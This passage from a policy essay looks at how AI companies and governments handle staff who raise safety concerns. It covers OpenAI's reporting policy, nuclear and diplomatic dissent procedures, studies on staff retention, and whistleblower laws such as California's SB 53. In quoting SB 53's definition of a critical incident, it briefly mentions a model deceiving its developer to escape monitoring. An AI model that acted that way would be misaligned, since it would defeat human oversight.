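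OpenAI published a three-page policy in October 2024. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised it for sending reports through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. The 2026 policy has 13 pages and puts Compliance in charge. AIWI had made 13 recommendations, five of which it considered critical, and judged that the new policy at least partly met eight of them, including three of the critical ones. OpenAI says it was already revising the policy when it received the recommendations, so they may not have caused the changes. AIWI also praised the new deadlines, but these apply to misconduct reports, not to safety concerns.

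AIWI couldn't tell how independent Compliance is of OpenAI's executives and lawyers, and OpenAI hasn't committed to publishing how often staff use the system or what happens to their reports. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their companies' policies, but no published survey appears to show how many.

AIWI advises insiders to see a lawyer before they report anything serious, even internally. It cites Securities and Exchange Commission figures showing that about 75 per cent of people in successful whistleblowing cases in 2021 had reported internally first, compared with 95 per cent of those in documented retaliation cases. Internal reporters outnumbered the rest by three to one in the first group and by 19 to one in the second. If the two groups were comparable, reporting internally would be about six times as risky, a much smaller difference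 than the 95 per cent figure alone suggests. They probably aren't fully comparable, but internal reporting may still be riskier because an employer can't easily punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

### The nuclear regulator's procedure for dissent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had a formal procedure for technical dissent for more than four decades. An NRC engineer who disagrees with a draft document can refuse to endorse it and attach her reasons, and managers must answer them. If the agency has already taken a position, she can file a Differing Professional Opinion.

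An engineer at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) who disagrees with a decision first tries to settle the matter informally, then submits her case in writing. A programme manager checks that it qualifies, and a senior manager appoints a panel, normally of three people who had no part in the decision. She can suggest names, and one member usually comes from her list. The panel agrees with her on what the dispute is about, examines the evidence and writes a report. The head of the office or region then gives her a written decision. She can appeal to the NRC's executive director for operations, its most senior career official, and can ask the agency to publish the file when the case is over.

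At OpenAI, the tester would have no say in who reviewed her concern, no promise of written reasons and no appeal.

Michael Peck's case shows the limits of the NRC's procedure. Peck had been the agency's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the Californian coast. In July 2013 he filed an opinion arguing that earthquakes on nearby faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for, and that the plant should shut down until its owner showed it was safe. The agency rejected his opinion in May 2014 and his appeal that September, and the reactors kept running throughout.

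Peck received a full hearing and may have been wrong. But the process took about 14 months, long enough for an AI company to release several generations of models, and it doesn't normally suspend the disputed decision.

NRC staff file only a handful of these opinions in a typical year. That may be because they settle most disagreements earlier, or because they are afraid to file. A 2018 study by the agency's own staff on reprisals against people who had raised differing views reported that some employees feared for their careers. The written rules forbid reprisals, but a manager who resents a dissenter can still give that person dull assignments for years.

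In 2016 seven engineers at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission bypassed its internal procedure and petitioned the agency as private citizens about an electrical fault that could disable safety equipment at nearly all American reactors. Their use of a process meant for the public suggests that even an established internal channel doesn't satisfy everyone.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposed a way to make staff less afraid to dissent. She was designing a hypothetical US government programme to build human-level AI, and wanted its dissent channel to resolve disputes, not just record them. A surrogate would argue the dissenter's case and take reviewers' questions, so that the dissenter could stay anonymous. The surrogate would need enough technical knowledge to answer those questions, and in a small team the topic of the complaint might still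 reveal who made it.

### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War. American diplomats can use it to raise policy disagreements without going through their superiors. The department's Policy Planning Staff passes the message to the secretary of state and other senior officials, and normally sends a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. The channel has no panel to examine the facts and no appeal process.

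On 13 July 2021, 23 people at the American embassy in Kabul used the State Department's dissent channel to warn that the Taliban were advancing quickly and that the Afghan government might soon collapse. They asked for a faster evacuation. The department said it was already planning for such dangers. Kabul fell on 15 August. The warning was accurate and reached the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, in time for him to act, but the channel did not require him to do what the diplomats asked.

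Diplomats have also used the State Department's Dissent Channel for mass protest. In January 2017, about a thousand of them signed a message against President Trump's ban on travel from seven mainly Muslim countries. His press secretary replied that they should "get with the program or they can go". The department's rules protected them from formal punishment, but the reply gave them little encouragement to use the channel again.

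The two American procedures suit different kinds of disagreement. A panel of engineers can judge whether a sabotage test was adequate, but it would be much less useful for deciding whether Anthropic should be racing OpenAI, because that depends on values and guesses about rivals as well as technical facts. For an objection like Coxon's, a company can probably offer no more than guaranteed delivery to the board and a serious answer. Like the Dissent Channel, OpenAI's procedure for safety concerns has no panel or appeal, but Compliance can decide not to send a concern to the top.

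### Whether channels prevent harm or resignations

Companies whose staff make more internal reports tend to get into less legal trouble. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) matched more than a million reports to the records of around a thousand American public companies. The reports came from NAVEX, a firm that provides reporting systems to other companies, including Anthropic's anonymous one. An increase of one standard deviation in reporting, which is a large but not extreme difference between companies, was associated with about 7 per cent fewer pending lawsuits and about 20 per cent less paid in settlements over three years.

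The reports may have helped managers fix problems before anyone sued. Alternatively, good managers may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits, and the study can't fully separate the two explanations. Most of the reports were about ordinary workplace matters, not catastrophic risks. The finding is still a good reason not to treat a small number of reports as a sign that a company is healthy.

Some evidence also suggests that channels help to keep staff. Daniel Spencer (1986) counted the ways employees could raise complaints, such as grievance procedures and meetings with management, at each of 111 American hospitals. Hospitals with more of these channels kept more of their nurses, whether or not there was a union. Hospitals that treated nurses well in other ways may also have set up more channels, so this correlation probably overstates the channels' effect.

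Rosemary Batt, Alexander Colvin and Jeffrey Keefe (2002) surveyed American telecommunications workplaces and found that fewer employees quit where there was a union, even after accounting for pay. At the unionised trucking companies that Delery and colleagues studied, by contrast, pay and benefits explained the lower quit rates. In the telecommunications survey, quit rates were also lower where staff took part in problem-solving groups or managed their own teams, but formal dispute procedures at non-union workplaces made no clear difference. Regularly taking part in decisions seems to have done more to keep people than being able to complain afterwards. If AI companies are similar, inviting testers to release meetings could do more to keep them than setting up a hotline.

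Staff can leave even where they have a channel for raising concerns. Elizabeth McClean, Ethan Burris and James Detert (2013) compared branches of a restaurant chain and found that speaking up was linked to more departures where managers lacked the influence, resources or inclination to change things, but not where managers could and would act. In their earlier study of restaurant managers, people who were thinking of leaving had already stopped speaking up. The two findings are compatible if staff first speak up, then see that nothing changes, then stop trying and eventually leave.

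A compliance officer with no authority over releases is in much the same position as a restaurant manager with no budget. She may listen carefully to a tester's concern and agree with it, but she can't delay the release, and the tester may resign anyway. AI researchers with good offers elsewhere have even less reason than restaurant staff to put up with a channel that can't change decisions.

### What a channel needs, and how to test it

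To keep safety-minded staff, a company has to give somebody who hears concerns the power to act on them in time. The simplest way is a short automatic hold. If a qualified employee reports a serious gap in testing, the release waits for perhaps three days while people outside her management chain review the report. Hastings-Woodhouse similarly wanted technical staff to be able to start an emergency pause. She pointed out that a system the US government created in 1959 for urgent intelligence cut the time for a warning to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

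Companies will worry about false alarms. In the earlier example of 100 releases, the selective reviewer objected to nine of the ten dangerous ones and nine of the 90 safe ones. If her objection alone triggered a three-day hold, the company would lose 27 days on safe releases. Requiring a second, equally good reviewer to agree independently would cut the false alarms from nine to about one, but the number of dangerous releases that escaped a hold would rise from one to about two. When a single dangerous release could be catastrophic, stopping one more is worth 27 days of delay spread over 100 releases.

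After the hold, the person who raised the concern should get a written answer with reasons and be able to appeal to directors who didn't make the decision. The channel also has to accept concerns about dangers that the rules allow. These measures might persuade the tester to stay, since she likes her job and wants one thing fixed, but they would not have persuaded Coxon, who objected to the race itself and would not have been satisfied by a better test.

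An outsider can read the policy to check whether it sets a deadline for handling safety concerns and whether the person raising one can reach the board without anyone's permission. To show how the policy works in practice, companies would need to publish figures such as how many concerns they received, how long they took to answer and how many changed a decision. AIWI also suggests publishing the share of reports that are anonymous. If that share falls while the total stays steady, staff are probably becoming less afraid.

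With the board's agreement, assessors could test the channel more strictly by submitting realistic trial reports and checking which ones reach somebody able to stop a release. If the channel lost one report in five, the chance of 14 trial reports all getting through would be only about 4 per cent (0.8¹⁴), so 14 successes would be fairly good evidence that it loses fewer.

Trial reports can't show whether the company punishes people for raising concerns, because they come from invented employees who have no careers to damage. To find out, assessors would have to interview staff who raised real concerns, including those who have since left, and compare their appraisals and promotions with those of similar colleagues who never reported anything. OpenAI and Anthropic have both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and those evaluators could do this.

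## Laws that protect staff who report dangers

A company can rewrite its own reporting policy, and an employee who thinks it has punished her for speaking up can do little unless the law protects her. California has had a law written for this situation since January 2026. It strongly protects some safety staff who tell the government about a very large danger, but it doesn't protect anyone who warns the public.

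### Why ordinary whistleblower law fits AI badly

Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish people for reporting wrongdoing, which usually means a breach of the law. An accountant who reports falsified accounts can name the statute that was broken, but a researcher who thinks her company is about to train a model it can't control usually can't, because no statute forbids it. "A Right to Warn" made this complaint in 2024. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) pointed out that a company might release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law.

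The United States has no single whistleblower law. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), the law protects federal civil servants who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, even if the danger is legal, but it protects most private employees only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. Congress passed some of these private-sector protections after disasters such as the collapse of Enron and the 2008 financial crisis.

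The San Francisco Public Press found that federal laws on aviation, motor vehicles and railways protect employees and contractors who report a safety hazard, even if no one has broken a law. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, covers employees in every industry, but only when they report violations.

### What SB 53 protects

California's Senate Bill 53 requires the largest AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also protects any "covered employee", defined as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

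A covered employee can report a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade human control.

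Staff whose jobs are covered by the law can report a danger before anything has happened. The law uses a list of incidents, most of which involve actual harm, to determine whose job is covered. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the law mostly protects people only after someone has been hurt, but this seems to confuse the definition of who is covered with the definition of what they can report.

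*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, notes that the threshold still excludes a risk of 49 deaths and a huge cyberattack directed by a human. It would almost certainly also have excluded Ryan Beiermeister's objections to ChatGPT's "adult mode", which included worries about child safety.

A covered employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. The law does not list journalists or outside researchers. LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes a member of Congress.

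Employees who aren't covered can still report violations under section 1102.5, and SB 53 gives them more violations to report. A large developer now breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework or makes a materially false statement about complying with it. If a company promises a sabotage test in its framework and skips it, any employee can tell the attorney general. But the company may weaken the framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Company lawyers may also prefer vague promises because precise ones give staff more to report.

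Companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also give covered employees an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Each quarter, they must share reports and responses with their officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. OpenAI's published policy promises much less to someone who raises a safety concern.

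An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation applies only if she has "reasonable cause" for the belief. A sincere employee with weak evidence could therefore be unprotected. LawAI adds that nothing explicitly stops a company from trying to identify an employee who uses the channel.

SB 53 also forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making these reports. An exit agreement like OpenAI's old one could still stop a safety tester from criticising the company in a newspaper, but it could not lawfully stop her from reporting to the attorney general while she was employed. The definition of a covered employee doesn't mention former staff, so it is less certain that the law would protect her after she left.

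If the company punishes her, she can sue. She has to show that her report was probably a contributing factor. The company must then prove, by the much higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. The higher standard matters because an employer can nearly always offer another explanation, such as poor performance. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the punishment would frighten her colleagues. An appeal doesn't suspend that order.

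The fines are far too small to deter a large company. LawAI puts the state's maximum fine at $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002 per cent of $500 million. The threat of a lawsuit probably matters more.

### An evaluator, a pretraining researcher and a contractor

Suppose an evaluator finds that a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and her managers plan to release it without new safeguards. SB 53 clearly covers her job and names this kind of danger. She can go to the attorney general without telling her manager. But if she goes to a newspaper because the release is tomorrow, the law doesn't protect her.

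A pretraining researcher at the same company may have seen the same results, but her job is to train models. LawAI thinks a court could read "covered employee" broadly enough to include everyone who works on information security, or narrowly enough to include only part of the safety team. Under the narrow reading, she has no protection if she reports a danger that breaks no law. She would still be protected if she told the attorney general that the company had published a false summary of the test.

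Jacob Coxon did this kind of work, but SB 53 would have given him very little protection, because the race he objected to is legal and a post on X is not a protected disclosure.

A contractor hired for six weeks to attack the model and look for faults is worse off than either, because SB 53 and section 1102.5 cover only employees. LawAI suggests that someone who has worked full-time for one company for a long time might persuade a court that he is really an employee, but a short project would make that difficult. If the six-week contractor reports the danger and the company doesn't renew his contract, he probably has no claim under either law.

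SB 53 does not protect outside evaluation firms. This is a bigger problem now than when the law passed, because Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Whether an evaluator keeps its access after reporting something embarrassing depends on its agreement with the company it is checking.

### Whether anyone has used the law

No lawsuit under SB 53's whistleblower section appears to have become public by early December 2026. Employees may have made reports without outsiders knowing, because the law exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests. The attorney general must publish anonymised, combined information about these reports each year from January 2027.

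The closest public case is that of Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer. He says the company fired him in September 2025 before he could present safety concerns about its Grok chatbot to leaders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). His complaint, Sanford Heisler's *Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), relies on older general employment laws, including section 1102.5. SB 53 had not taken effect when he lost his job.

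OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 could have been a better test of the law. They probably held covered jobs, but they believe the company punished them partly for working with outside researchers, and the law does not protect disclosures to such people. If they had also reported a catastrophic danger to their managers, they might have a claim based on that report.

*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. Any covered employees who gave those warnings could have gone to the attorney general if they had reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The first page of the attorney general's complaint, *The People of the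 State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws. It is not publicly known whether an insider helped start the case.

### The European Union, New York and Congress

| Law | Who can report | Can they report a danger that is legal? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Covered employees; other employees can report violations under section 1102.5 | Covered employees can, if it is catastrophic | In force since 1 January 2026 |
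| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors and others with a working relationship | Not directly | Extended to the AI Act on 2 August 2026 |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | Yes | In force; the RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027 |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees; a later version adds contractors | Yes | Apparently not passed |

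The European Union's Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and since August 2026 this has included breaches of the AI Act. The Act requires companies with the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a company that ignores a danger could be in breach, and staff who report it could be protected. The directive also protects people who go public if the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent, whereas SB 53 does not explicitly protect going public.

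The European AI Office, which enforces the rules on these models, has an online tool for whistleblowers. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments passed in 2026, postponed other parts of the AI Act but doesn't appear to have changed these protections. Their main limit is that employees can enforce them only if EU law governs their contracts (METR, 2026), which excludes most staff in San Francisco and Google DeepMind's staff in London. Since the late 1990s, however, British law has protected workers who report dangers to health or safety.

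New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets similar safety rules to SB 53 but requires companies to report incidents faster. The San Francisco Public Press reports that New York will rely on its existing whistleblower law to protect AI staff. That law already protects staff who report a substantial and specific danger to the public, with no 50-person threshold, so a pretraining researcher in New York is better protected than one in California. An Illinois law, also due to take effect in January, largely copies SB 53, but METR thinks one of its clauses may protect disclosures to the press because the clause doesn't specify who must receive the report.

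Senator Charles Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect AI staff who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed almost the same terms, extended to cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote, because Congress has to pass that bill.

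Neither version appears to have become law by early December. A bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January has to start again in the new Congress, where Democrats will have the majority (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). Until Congress acts, protection will depend on the state where someone works. Even state laws may not be secure, since President Trump signed an order in December 2025 directing the US attorney general to sue to overturn state AI rules.

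### Whether protection and rewards work

The best-known evidence comes from corporate fraud. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17 per cent of the frauds that companies did not disclose themselves. Auditors exposed 10 per cent and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7 per cent, although looking for fraud was part of their job.

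In 82 per cent of cases where the employee who exposed a fraud was named, that employee said the company had dismissed them, pushed them to quit or significantly changed their responsibilities. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act strengthened legal protection in 2002, but employees did not expose a larger share of frauds afterwards. The study covered only about two years under the new law, so it could have missed a slow improvement.

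Financial rewards seem to have made more difference. Under the False Claims Act, someone who reveals a fraud against the US government can receive 15 to 30 per cent of what the government recovers. The law often applies in health care because the government pays for so much of it. Employees exposed 41 per cent of frauds in health care, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Those in the sample who won rewards received about $47 million on average. The health-care group was small, and false medical bills may be easier for staff to spot than other frauds, so the rewards may not explain the whole difference.

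Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied court rulings that changed the incentives to file under the False Claims Act. Stronger incentives brought more cases, and the government joined and settled a larger share of them. This suggests that the extra cases rewards attract are not mostly worthless, as some people worry they are.

SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward, and copying the False Claims Act would not produce a large one. The highest penalty for breaking SB 53's safety rules is $1 million per violation, so a 15 to 30 per cent share would be at most $150,000 to $300,000 per violation, compared with the $600,000 of shares a year earned by the researcher in the earlier pay example. A report that prevents a disaster may also lead to no penalty, and so to no reward. To match the incentives in health care, a legislature would have to pay from public funds according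 to how serious the danger was, which is much harder for officials to judge than how much money was stolen.

### Trade secrets and security

Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and all employees. Legislators removed protection for most of these people in September 2025, shortly before the bill passed. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had raised concerns about insiders revealing proprietary information. He thought that if too many people had protection, more of them would use it unfairly against the companies.

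But excluding people by job title is a poor way to keep secrets. SB 53 already restricts who can receive a covered employee's report, and it requires the attorney general to strongly consider trade secrets and security before passing one on. Legislators could apply the same rules to reports from pretraining researchers and contractors. Bommasani and colleagues identified a more practical difficulty: companies might have to set up extra reporting channels and legal arrangements for contractors.

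Trade secrets are a better argument against protecting public disclosures than against protecting confidential reports to officials. When xAI challenged another California law, which requires companies to publish information about their training data, it argued that such data are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A confidential report leaves most of that value intact, but a newspaper article may not. The EU compromises by protecting public disclosure mainly as a last resort.

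Federal law lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to the government or a lawyer when reporting a suspected legal violation. This doesn't cover someone reporting a danger that breaks no law, so a new AI law would need to extend the protection to them.

The security objection is more serious, because a detailed report could contain instructions for making a pathogen or stealing a model, and a hostile government might break into the office that receives it. An employee can often avoid this risk by naming the test and its result without attaching the model's answers. If investigators need the answers, they can read them on a secure system. LawAI also says that California's agencies need access to specialists who can judge such reports. Better facilities and expert staff would address these problems more directly than letting fewer people report.

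### Whether protection keeps people in their jobs

Legal protection makes it easier to speak up, as Gehlbach's voice subsidy does. Staff who can report a danger and keep their jobs have less reason to leave, so some who would otherwise resign are likely to stay and object. In California, this applies most clearly to evaluators with evidence of a specific danger.

She may still leave if nothing happens. LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company hasn't broken the law, and that the state's emergency office, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make them change course. So an official could believe everything she reports and still be unable to stop the release, which would leave her in much the same position as the restaurant staff whose managers couldn't change anything.

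Staff who have already resigned need to know that their former employer can't cancel their shares or sue them for speaking. SB 53's ban on restrictive contracts may help them talk to officials, but it doesn't give them a right to talk to the public. The LASST AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund, which METR lists among its resources for whistleblowers, helps pay legal fees, and this may help them more than protection against dismissal.

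The law could also change what outsiders learn. If an evaluator reports a danger to the attorney general instead of resigning publicly, officials may get much better evidence than a resignation letter would give them, but the public would see only an anonymised yearly total that includes the report. That is a good exchange as long as officials can act on the report.

No study appears to have measured whether SB 53 has affected resignations. A researcher with company records could compare departures among covered and uncovered staff before and after January 2026. If the law makes people stay, departures should have fallen more, or risen less, among covered staff. The result would be hard to interpret because 2026 was an unusual year in which OpenAI also reorganised its safety teams. New York's broader law could provide a second comparison if enough frontier AI staff work there.
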